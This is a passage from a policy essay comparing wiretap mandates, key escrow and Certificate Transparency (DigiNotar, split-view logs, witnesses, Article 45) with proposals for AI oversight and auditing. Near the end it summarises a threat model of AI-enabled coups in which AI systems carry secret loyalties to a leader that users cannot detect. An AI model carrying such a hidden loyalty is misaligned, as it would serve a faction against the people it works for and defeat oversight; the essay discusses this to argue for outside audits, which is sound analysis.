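The wiretap information, by contrast, could show Chinese intelligence which of its agents the FBI was watching, and carriers had it only because they carry out surveillance for the government. Some of it would exist without CALEA, since American police tapped telephones long before 1994. But CALEA requires every carrier to maintain an intercept system, so a hacker who gets into any carrier has one to look for.

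It is unclear how the hackers got the private calls and texts. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted top officials' communications through the lawful intercept systems. The FBI's list does not link that targeting to the intercept systems, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the government had not disclosed which systems the hackers targeted. If the hackers did use the intercept systems, CALEA gave them a ready-made way to pick a person and listen. Otherwise, they found another way to reach calls inside the network, as the intruders in Athens might have done.

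Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper, takes the stronger view that CALEA made the hack possible. He told Congress so in April 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In written testimony quoted by the security engineer Alec Muffett, Blaze calls wiretap interfaces in every switch "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries". His view is too strong as an explanation of how the hackers got in, given what investigators found at the two companies, but more convincing as an explanation of what they could do afterwards. As a modest remedy, Blaze proposes testing the interfaces rigorously and continually, and leaving them off wherever no wiretap is active.

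In February 2026 it was still unconfirmed whether the hackers had left American networks.

### The FBI's own surveillance records

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in one of its unclassified systems, which held data from pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. The intruders got in through a third party and probably saw the phone numbers of people the bureau was monitoring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers*. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) adds that the system contained personal information on the subjects of investigations. "Major incident" is a legal category for serious breaches of federal systems, which the FBI must report to Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not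 confirm. In its public statement, the FBI did not say how long the intruders had access.

This was another takeover by outsiders, but of a system at the FBI, which receives the data. CALEA obliges carriers to hand over this kind of data, and the attackers didn't need a flaw in a carrier's intercept equipment to steal it. The FBI would have had the same problem if it had collected the same records without any mandate. Even phone numbers alone can help a foreign intelligence service decide which of its contacts to drop. The data became a target because the FBI gathered it in one place, and a central store of AI training records would carry a similar risk.

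### Telecom Italia

In Italy, the suspects already had access, so firewalls and passwords would have done little to stop them. In 2006 police arrested about 20 people in an investigation centred on Giuliano Tavaroli, the former head of security at Telecom Italia. Those arrested included police officers and members of the Carabinieri, the military police, according to *20 arrests at Telecom Italia*. The charges included criminal association aimed at corruption. Prosecutors also investigated Marco Mancini, a senior officer in military intelligence.

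Accounts of the affair usually say that 5,000 to 6,000 people were wiretapped over about ten years from 1996. That number is disputed. Marco Tronchetti Provera, a former chairman of Telecom Italia, called the company a victim and said that 344 pages of official documents contained "not one line that speaks of wiretaps by Telecom Italia", Fierce Network reported.

The evidence on call records is firmer. *Telecom Italia wiretapping scandal* (2006), from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes a system called Radar that could record sensitive information about millions of Italians. Prosecutors in Milan and Telecom Italia's own auditors both found it. A separate inquiry in Rome began with a marital separation in which a wife confronted her husband with phone calls that proved he was unfaithful. She could only have learned of the calls from the company's records. Blitz Quotidiano,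 an Italian news site, reports that somebody had obtained the records illegally through a flaw in Radar, which the company had built for a lawful purpose.

This case therefore combines insider abuse with use beyond the original purpose, and the part a mandate played depends on what the insiders took. A telephone company needs call records to bill its customers, so a corrupt employee could sell them even in a country with no wiretap law. If the insiders also tapped phones illegally, the mandate would have played a part, because magistrates' requests for lawful taps passed through Tavaroli, which would have put the means of tapping within his reach. CALEA requires an employee to take part in each interception, which protects customers from the police acting alone but not from the employee. Protecting them from the employee requires someone outside the security department to compare the taps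 with the court orders.

The Italian government issued an emergency decree on wiretapping in September 2006, and the data protection authority forbade anyone to publish the contents of the illegal files, according to EDRi's *Italian authorities messed up by the wiretapping scandal*.

### What the police get from it

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a count of wiretaps every year. Its *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps, split almost evenly between federal and state judges. By the end of the year, they had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions. Wiretaps from earlier years led to another 1,341 arrests and 1,217 convictions that had not been reported before. Drugs were the most serious offence named in just over half of the applications, and homicide or assault in about 6 percent. The average wiretap cost about $93,000, which gives investigators a good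 reason to use them sparingly.

The true number of uses is higher. According to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the count leaves out both most pen registers and surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers spies and foreign agents. But not all of the arrests are due to CALEA, because police would have managed some of these wiretaps without a built-in capability. Nobody has published an estimate of how many.

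Judges authorised less than half as many wiretaps in 2025 as in 2015, when they authorised 4,148. Encryption has also become a real obstacle since 2010. In 2025 investigators encountered it in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of those, more than a quarter of all wiretaps authorised that year. A carrier's switch can copy encrypted messages but can't decrypt them. The benefit of the mandate is therefore shrinking, while the intercept equipment remains in networks that serve almost everyone.

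None of this proves that the mandate was a mistake. Thousands of arrests a year, some for murder, are a substantial benefit, but they are hard to weigh against the substantial harm of a foreign intelligence service stealing wiretap information. One reason is that the arrests are counted, while most of the damage from espionage is secret.

### Regulators after the breaches

Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. The American response to Salt Typhoon has been milder.

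On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, and fixing known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made a wide range of communications companies write and follow cybersecurity plans.

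Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The privacy group EPIC (2025) defended it, with support from Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC rescinded the ruling and dropped the proposed rules.

The FCC argued mainly that section 105 covers interceptions "within its switching premises", whereas the earlier ruling had extended the duty to every part of a carrier's network. It also held that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, after public comment. These objections are reasonable. In trying to prevent the misuse of a wiretap law, the earlier FCC had itself used that law for something Congress may never have intended. The FCC's practical argument, that carriers had voluntarily agreed to fix flaws faster and tighten access to their systems, was weaker. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna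 M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) replied that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to deal with such weaknesses.

Carriers must still build the intercept function, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as requiring them to secure the rest of the network. The hackers started in that other part of the network at the two companies investigators described.

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which a working group would write voluntary security practices for telecoms, with no penalty for carriers that ignored them. Carriers could hire an independent assessor to certify that they follow the practices, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

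## Website certificates and the public logs that check them

The web's certificate system concentrates the power to certify websites, because a browser will trust a site if any one of many organisations vouches for it. This differs from key escrow and wiretap mandates, which concentrate the power to see private communications. In 2011 an intruder took over one of the certifying organisations and used its signature to spy on Iranians. Engineers responded by creating public logs of everything these organisations sign. Some proposals for AI training records now use the same design.

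### How a browser recognises a website

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser has to encrypt the connection and check that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. Without that check, the customer could have an encrypted connection to an impostor. The website therefore sends a *certificate*, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. It then proves that it owns that name by using the matching private key to complete the connection, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains. An impostor can copy the certificate but doesn't have the private key.

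A *certificate authority* signs the certificate after checking at least that the applicant controls the domain. Browser and operating system makers each keep a list of authorities they trust, called a *root store*, and install it with their software. An authority on the list can also sign the keys of other authorities, so the browser follows a chain of signatures from the website's certificate up to a key it already has.

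A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. Even if Google buys all its certificates from one careful company, the browser will still accept a certificate for google.com from a careless company on the list that Google has never dealt with. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of trusted authorities at about 600 and concluded that the web was only as secure as the weakest of them.

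Having so many authorities prevents one kind of chokepoint, because a website that one authority refuses can go to another. But each new authority is another organisation that can vouch falsely for any website.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published an interim report by its chief executive, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, and a final report by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), *Black Tulip*.

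On 17 June 2011, the intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software. The intruder reached the network with the signing machines on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept the signing machines in a physically well-protected room, but a single user name and password gave access to all of them over the network, and the password was weak enough for a computer to guess. ENISA noted that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard.

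Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, in names including Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Mossad. There may have been more that didn't appear in DigiNotar's logs, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same machines the intruder controlled.

Most of the known harm came from one certificate, which covered all of Google's subdomains. The attacker redirected Iranians who were trying to reach Google, probably by planting false entries in the directories that translate domain names into network addresses. Their browsers accepted the certificate as valid. The attacker could then collect passwords, or the login cookies that give access to a mailbox without a password.

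Investigators could estimate the number of victims because browsers check with the authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server received such requests about the Google certificate from 298,140 IP addresses. Prins placed more than 99 percent of them in Iran. The final report lowered this to 95 percent, but a sample of the rest were mostly proxies and other services that hide a user's location, so almost all the victims were probably in Iran. The number of people is less certain because a household can share one address and some old browsers never sent the request.

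That validity check was fail-open, meaning that DigiNotar's server normally returned "good" for a certificate it had no record of, as the technical standard prescribed. The intruder's Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so the server would have returned "good" for it until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August.

DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks by then. On 19 July it found and revoked 128 false certificates, and the next day it found another 129. On 28 July it discovered that computers in Iran were checking false certificates. It hired a security firm and believed it had contained the intrusion, but it did not warn the public. The mass interception began around 4 August. The interception came to light only when Google's browser, Chrome, warned a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum. The public learned of the breach 41 days after DigiNotar did,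 and nearly all the known interception took place during that delay.

Nobody could list all the false certificates, so browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores. This also broke legitimate Dutch websites. The Dutch state took over the company's operations in early September, and DigiNotar went bankrupt. Removal is the browser makers' main sanction, but it would have been much harder to use against a bigger company. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be too large to fail.

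### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system for making false certificates visible. It uses append-only logs, public records that accept new entries but expose any attempt to remove or alter an old one. Major browsers have required it since 2018. Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, and Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, describe how it works:

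1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends an advance copy to several logs.
2. Each log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Many logs allow themselves 24 hours, while a newer type may take no more than a minute.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate. Browsers generally demand at least two, from different logs, and refuse the connection otherwise.
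4. Each log adds the certificate to a *hash tree* and signs the tree's top hash. The signed result is a *tree head*.
5. Services called *monitors* download all the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates they never ordered.

To build the tree, the log hashes each certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. With four certificates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top hash is H(*h*<sub>ab</sub>, *h*<sub>cd</sub>), where *h*<sub>ab</sub> = H(*h*<sub>a</sub>, *h*<sub>b</sub>) and *h*<sub>cd</sub> = H(*h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>d</sub>). Changing any certificate changes the top hash.

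An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the tree. For *d*, the log supplies only *h*<sub>c</sub> and *h*<sub>ab</sub>. The person checking hashes *d*, combines that hash with *h*<sub>c</sub> to get *h*<sub>cd</sub>, combines *h*<sub>cd</sub> with *h*<sub>ab</sub>, and checks that the result matches the top hash the log signed. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with one billion entries has 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds one more hash.

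A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the tree grows from four certificates to eight. The old top hash covers the left half of the new tree, so the log only has to supply the hash of the right half. Anyone can hash the two together and compare the result with the new top hash. If the log had altered one of the first four certificates, the result would not match.

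These proofs don't help a bank find false certificates in its own name, because the tree lists certificates in order of arrival, so somebody has to read all of them. The monitoring company SSLMate keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. Most domain owners would rather subscribe to a monitor, but then they have to trust it not to miss anything. Dahlberg and Pulls proposed that logs also sort each new batch by domain name, so that an owner could verify that the monitor had left nothing out.

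Certificate Transparency would probably have made the DigiNotar attack much shorter. Modern browsers would have rejected the false Google certificate if the intruder had kept it out of the logs. If the intruder had logged it, Google could have seen it within about a day, but it actually stayed valid for seven weeks. The record would also have been on computers the intruder did not control. But the system detects false certificates only after an authority has issued them, so a quick attack can succeed before anyone reacts.

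Public logs also create privacy problems. Hicks points out that people can search them for email addresses, business relationships and unannounced products. A browser that requests an inclusion proof from a log also reveals which site its user is visiting, so most browsers rely on the log's signed promise instead.

### Split views, gossip and witnesses

In a *split view* attack, a dishonest log operator keeps two trees. The operator shows the victim a tree that includes a false certificate for a bank, and shows monitors a tree without it. Both trees can pass every inclusion and consistency check, as long as the operator never switches anyone from one tree to the other. Requiring two timestamps makes the attack harder, because the attacker needs two logs to take part as well as a certificate authority.

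The victim and the monitor could expose the fraud by comparing tree heads. If no consistency proof can connect the two, the log's signatures on them are evidence against it. Systems for exchanging tree heads in this way are called *gossip*. They are simple in theory, but it is hard for browsers to share tree heads without revealing which sites their users have visited. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) found no gossip system in wide use and suggested having internet routers collect the tree heads instead. Five years later, Hicks reported that gossip was still not widespread.

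Independent *witnesses* are another solution. A witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof from the log that the new tree extends the old one. Browsers would accept a tree head only if enough witnesses had signed it.

Suppose there are ten witnesses and browsers require seven signatures. A log with two conflicting trees needs seven signatures on each, or 14 in total, so at least four witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. But if any four witnesses go offline or refuse to sign, only six are left and the log cannot get a new tree head accepted. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, a log needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to support conflicting trees, and *n* − *k* + 1 absent witnesses are enough to block it. Requiring nine signatures instead of seven raises the number of dishonest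 witnesses needed from four to eight, but lowers the number needed to block the log from four to two. Requiring more signatures therefore protects better against cheating but makes blocking easier, unless the system also adds witnesses.

### Who decides which authorities and logs count

Certificate Transparency lets anyone discover a bad certificate authority, but only a browser maker can do much about it. Hicks concludes that this concentrates power in companies such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. They decide which authorities go into their root stores, and some of them also decide which logs to accept.

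Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* states that Chrome includes logs at its team's "sole discretion" and may remove them "at any time, and for any reason". Google tests the logs itself, including whether they show everyone the same records. This gives some protection against split views, but makes the public depend on Google's tests.

Apple keeps its own list of approved logs. When it was late to add two new logs run by the certificate authority DigiCert, certificates that relied on either log did not work on Apple devices, although Chrome had already approved both. A website needs certificates that satisfy both Apple and Google to work on iPhones and in Chrome, so each company has something close to a veto over a log.

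Few organisations run logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, April 2026) shows which logs the authorities use. The post and the discussion that followed mention eight operators: Google, DigiCert, Sectigo, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt, Geomys, IPng and TrustAsia. This isn't an official count. Use is more concentrated than that number suggests, since most authorities rely on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Let's Encrypt appeared to be the only authority that spread its certificates evenly.

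Some of this concentration is left over from an old browser policy that required a timestamp from at least one Google log. Many certificate authorities kept using Google's logs after the requirement ended. DigiCert and Sectigo are also certificate authorities, and each records many of its certificates in its own logs. Both also use Google's logs, which reduces the serious conflict of interest they would have if they used only their own.

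New operators can join the log system. The network operator IPng started two production logs in the summer of 2025, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Cloudflare has had more trouble with a new set of logs that run on its own software. In March 2026, a reply to Vasily in *Static CT Logs* explained that Chrome had marked these logs as rejected because they were intermittently unavailable. That is a sensible reason, but Google still controlled the decision.

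Other software makers have also come to depend on Chrome's list of logs, against Google's wishes. Google forbids other applications to use the list for enforcement, but some did, and several broke badly when Google updated it. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* warns developers that their apps will break if they keep using the list this way.

Browser makers have used their power to protect people from a government. Kazakhstan had internet providers install a root certificate that let the state read encrypted web traffic. Windows Central's *Mozilla, Google, and Apple block Kazakhstan's spy-certificate* reported that the three companies blocked it in their browsers. Few people outside the Kazakh government would object to that decision, but it meant that three foreign companies overruled a state inside its own territory.

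### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to take back some of this power. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic identification had created *qualified website authentication certificates*. These identify the person or company behind a website, and the authorities that issue them need approval from an EU member state. Few websites used the certificates. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them and display the owner's identity.

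Supporters had a reasonable case. An ordinary certificate may prove only that somebody controls a domain, so a fraudster who controls a misspelled version of a bank's address can get a valid one. Browsers used to highlight certificates issued after stricter identity checks, but the major ones had stopped by 2020, after disputed studies suggested that this did little for users. Supporters also objected that private companies were setting the rules for the web without public regulation.

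The dispute escalated in 2023, when a draft leaked from the closed negotiations. The Record quoted a clause under which the certificates "shall not be subject to any mandatory requirements" beyond those in the regulation. Read strictly, this could have stopped browsers from requiring authorities to log the certificates. Mozilla objected that browsers would have to trust authorities chosen by governments and could not remove those that misbehaved. In the worst case, a government could order an approved authority to sign a false certificate, which browsers would have to accept, and use it to intercept traffic, as the DigiNotar intruder had done.

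More than 500 scientists and several campaign groups eventually signed an open letter, according to Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*. In *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023), the Internet Society asked the EU to restore earlier wording that let browsers respond to security breaches. Supporters called the warnings disinformation and said the approved authorities already followed the industry's own rules.

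The European Union adopted the final text in April 2024. Browsers must recognise the certificates and display the identity in them. Recital 65, part of the regulation's preamble, limits recognition to accepting the certificate as evidence of who is behind the site, and leaves browsers free to decide how to secure connections, authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. The final text kept the clause against further mandatory requirements, so the critics' main protection is in the preamble, which guides how courts read the law but is weaker than an article.

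A technical standard published in early 2025 offers two ways to comply. In the first, the state-approved certificate also secures the connection, so its issuer has to be in the browser's root store like any other authority. In the second, an ordinary certificate secures the connection, and a separate one, linked to it by a digital signature, states the owner's identity. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) notes that the second way is much more work for browsers and websites, but it keeps the system for identifying owners separate from the one for securing connections. A government-approved authority can then name a site's owner without gaining the power to impersonate the site.

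The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopted this standard for browsers, with effect from 6 January 2027, and repeated that browsers remain free to decide on web security. To prepare, Firefox added code in version 146 to verify both kinds of certificate, as the developer keeler recorded in *extend 1-QWAC API to also be able to verify 2-QWAC certificate chains*.

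This is a fairly good compromise. Governments can certify identities, but the regulation gives them no way to make browsers accept a false encryption key. It also barely changes the browser makers' control over authorities and logs, which was one of the supporters' complaints.

Article 45a could still bring browser makers into conflict with national supervisors. It lets a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach take precautionary measures against specific certificates, but the browser maker must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and decides that the certificates may keep their approved status, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures. A browser maker that still believes the certificates are dangerous would then have to choose between complying with the request and protecting its users.

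## How far the experience with encryption applies to AI

Opponents of AI oversight often point to the history of encryption. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares shutdown switches in AI chips to the Clipper chip. Nvidia sells AI chips and would rather not build such switches, but people with nothing to sell make similar comparisons. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the 1990s controls on encryption as a warning in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

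1. An AI overseer would gather valuable secrets in one place, as an escrow agent would have gathered keys.
2. It would have to act quickly, so it could not protect those secrets well.
3. Governments would use the system for purposes other than safety.
4. Rival governments would demand the same powers.
5. The oversight would make AI products less secure for everyone who uses them.
6. Without the oversight, power over AI would be more widely spread.

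If all six premises were true, AI oversight would be about as bad an idea as mandatory key escrow. The premises about secrets, speed, purposes and rival governments hold for only some kinds of oversight. The premise about less secure products is mostly wrong for audits, and the one about the spread of power doesn't account for how much power AI developers already have.

### Secrets and speed

An overseer might collect model weights, training logs and lists of unpatched security flaws. Sastry and colleagues warn that such collections would attract thieves, and add that developers sometimes keep the details regulators would want secret even from most of their own staff.

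Escrow would have preserved session keys that modern software deletes, whereas an AI developer has to keep its weights anyway to run the model, so an overseer's copy only adds a second place to steal them from. That can still matter a lot if one agency holds copies from many developers. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing their weights to theft. The chance that all ten lose them in the same year is practically zero. If one agency holds copies from all ten and is just as well protected, there is a 2 percent chance per year that a single break-in takes everything. An auditor who examines the weights on the developer's own computers and leaves with only a written finding does not create this risk.

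Speed is less of a problem for AI. Escrow agents would have had to answer the police within minutes, but testing a model can take weeks. The developer may push for a shallow test because it wants to start selling, but that doesn't require anyone to keep a master key online. Emergency shutdowns are the exception, because a remote off switch is useful only if somebody can operate it at any hour. Sastry and colleagues list manipulation of such switches among the risks of controlling compute.

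### Other purposes and other governments

American officials had already stretched export law to influence the design of encryption products, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic stretched it again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a licence requirement that was sent by letter to one company and covered even its foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the government applied technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model. The government had not published the order when Just Security (2026) analysed it. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

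This supports the prediction that governments will stretch whatever powers they have. The National Law Review describes a thirty-year escalation, from the Clipper proposal through court orders against Apple to the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic. But the June order also weakens the case against building oversight systems, because officials did not need such a system to issue it. Refusing to set up an AI testing office would not have protected Anthropic, but a statute making such an office the only lawful way to block a model might have.

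The problem of rival governments is easier to manage for models than for messages. If the American and Chinese governments can both read a conversation between an American and a Chinese user, neither user has any privacy. But a government's decision on whether to approve a model can apply only within its own country. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that China requires a security assessment before any public AI service launches, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. A Chinese refusal does not affect users in Brazil, but the June order did, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

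Chips are closer to the encryption case, since a chip either contains a tracker or doesn't. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features in its H20 chip, while members of the US Congress were proposing a bill to require chip security measures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it rules out backdoors and kill switches.

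### Checking a product without weakening it

A messaging network has to work the same way for everyone on it. Signal's *NDSS Keynote* (2024) argues that undermining such a network in one place corrupts it everywhere, so a British law could expose dissidents from Belarus. An audit does not have this effect, because it leaves the model's weights and the product customers get unchanged. It does create some risk for the developer, because a thief could bribe or impersonate any outsider with access. A change to the product itself, such as a chip that accepts remote commands, is a closer parallel to an encryption backdoor.

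Key escrow would also have reached hundreds of thousands of software developers and, by now, billions of users, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating these large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models or their uses. A system with ten members is much easier to secure than one with a million, and its staff can get to know each member. A small system is also easier to abuse, because an official who wants to stop the leading models has to write to only a few companies.

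Another difference is that a developer who releases a dangerous model may endanger people who never used it, while someone who chooses weak encryption mostly endangers their own messages. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would earn $20 billion from a release that has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and it can still expect to profit. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise says that the profits are private while the harms fall on society. Encryption also harms third parties when it hides a serious crime, but on a smaller scale. This difference in scale gives outsiders a better claim to check AI developers than the police had to read everyone's messages.

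### Does oversight concentrate power or check it?

Users kept their own keys when the United States gave up on escrow, but if governments gave up on AI oversight, power would stay with the companies that have the strongest models. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Many supporters of oversight would agree but draw the opposite conclusion about what governments should do.

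Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He claims that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a restricted service. The developer's staff can still study and modify the full model and use it to build better ones. Howard argues that the gap between insiders and everyone else then grows, and ambitious people try to close it by stealing the weights, spending about $100 million on a model of their own, or getting themselves appointed to the bodies that make the decisions. He describes the licensing board as "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate high-risk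 uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and encourage open models.

His argument is strong against licences but much weaker against inspection. He even wants safety checks and audits before AI is connected to some kinds of infrastructure. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is hard to reconcile with his own fear of insiders, who can use a powerful model long before the public hears of it. Rules that apply only to public uses would not cover this private use.

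Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity did. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such policies reduce the number of suppliers, and when thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The policies also let fewer outside researchers study the models, and if the weights leak, a society that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence ready. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that this is a gamble, because open models would help if AI develops as they expect but could make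 a superintelligent system harder to control.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from a different danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but AI systems that do the same work might not. A head of state or a company's chief executive could make these systems loyal to them personally, build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, or keep the strongest capabilities for a small group. A competitor could not easily discover a secret loyalty by using the finished product. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outside experts to look for it, and want developers to tell several independent bodies what their models can do and how the developers use them. Because a government might itself attempt the coup, their argument does not support putting one minister in charge of this oversight.

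These positions are closer than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency, and their 2026 essay counts auditing as common ground between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't. Davidson and colleagues mainly want outsiders to be able to see what is happening, while Howard mainly opposes a board with the power to grant or refuse permission. The main dispute is over blocking a release, and it depends largely on how long a block would keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months at most, because open models follow so closely behind. If they are right, a permanent licensing office would be hard to justify for such a short delay. But a few months could matter a great deal if defenders used them to repair their systems, which is partly why Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing before release.

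Several writers tried to combine the two concerns. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends both competing developers and independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions.

### Changed views in 2026

The most prominent change of mind came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an essay of 10 June 2026, he called for mandatory third-party testing and wrote that for models with unacceptable risks "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", as reported in the Miami Herald. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a reversal of Anthropic's long-standing position. Two days after the essay, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models. The company did not withdraw the proposal.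 In a statement repeated by EIN Presswire (2026), it said that the power to block belonged in a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's scheme cannot block a release, while in Anthropic's the government can block or reverse one. Both companies have an interest in which rules are adopted. An earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, treated lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. A rich developer can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor. This suspicion doesn't fit the June order well, though, because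 the order hurt Anthropic, which had asked for the blocking power.

The order also revived a commercial argument from the encryption debate. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* maintains that key escrow failed chiefly because industry persuaded the government that it would hold back American technology companies abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the same thing happening with AI. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised that no border could cut users off from it, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Z.ai can't have built its model overnight, so only the timing and the advertising could be responses to the order. Chinese open models had also already been gaining for well over a year, and their share on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024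 to a majority in 2026. Still, a veto does more economic damage when customers can leave, and that may be one reason the order lasted days while the encryption controls lasted years.

### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues support using compute to govern AI, and they cite Howard when they list centralisation of power among the risks. They suggest five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.
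2. Protect private information. In future, hardware might tell a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, which takes a single bit.
3. Impose controls in advance only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
4. Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Limit in law what officials may demand and from whom, and add procedural safeguards such as public consultation, court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

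The exemption for small users can be very generous. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one of its thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues assume that a chip performs 990 trillion operations per second at its peak, runs at 30 percent of that, and costs $5.60 an hour to rent. On those assumptions, a run at the threshold takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs around $520 million, far beyond the means of any student or small start-up. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability every year. A regulator must then either let some dangerous models go unchecked or lower the threshold until it covers many more people, so the annual review could widen the system as easily as narrow it.

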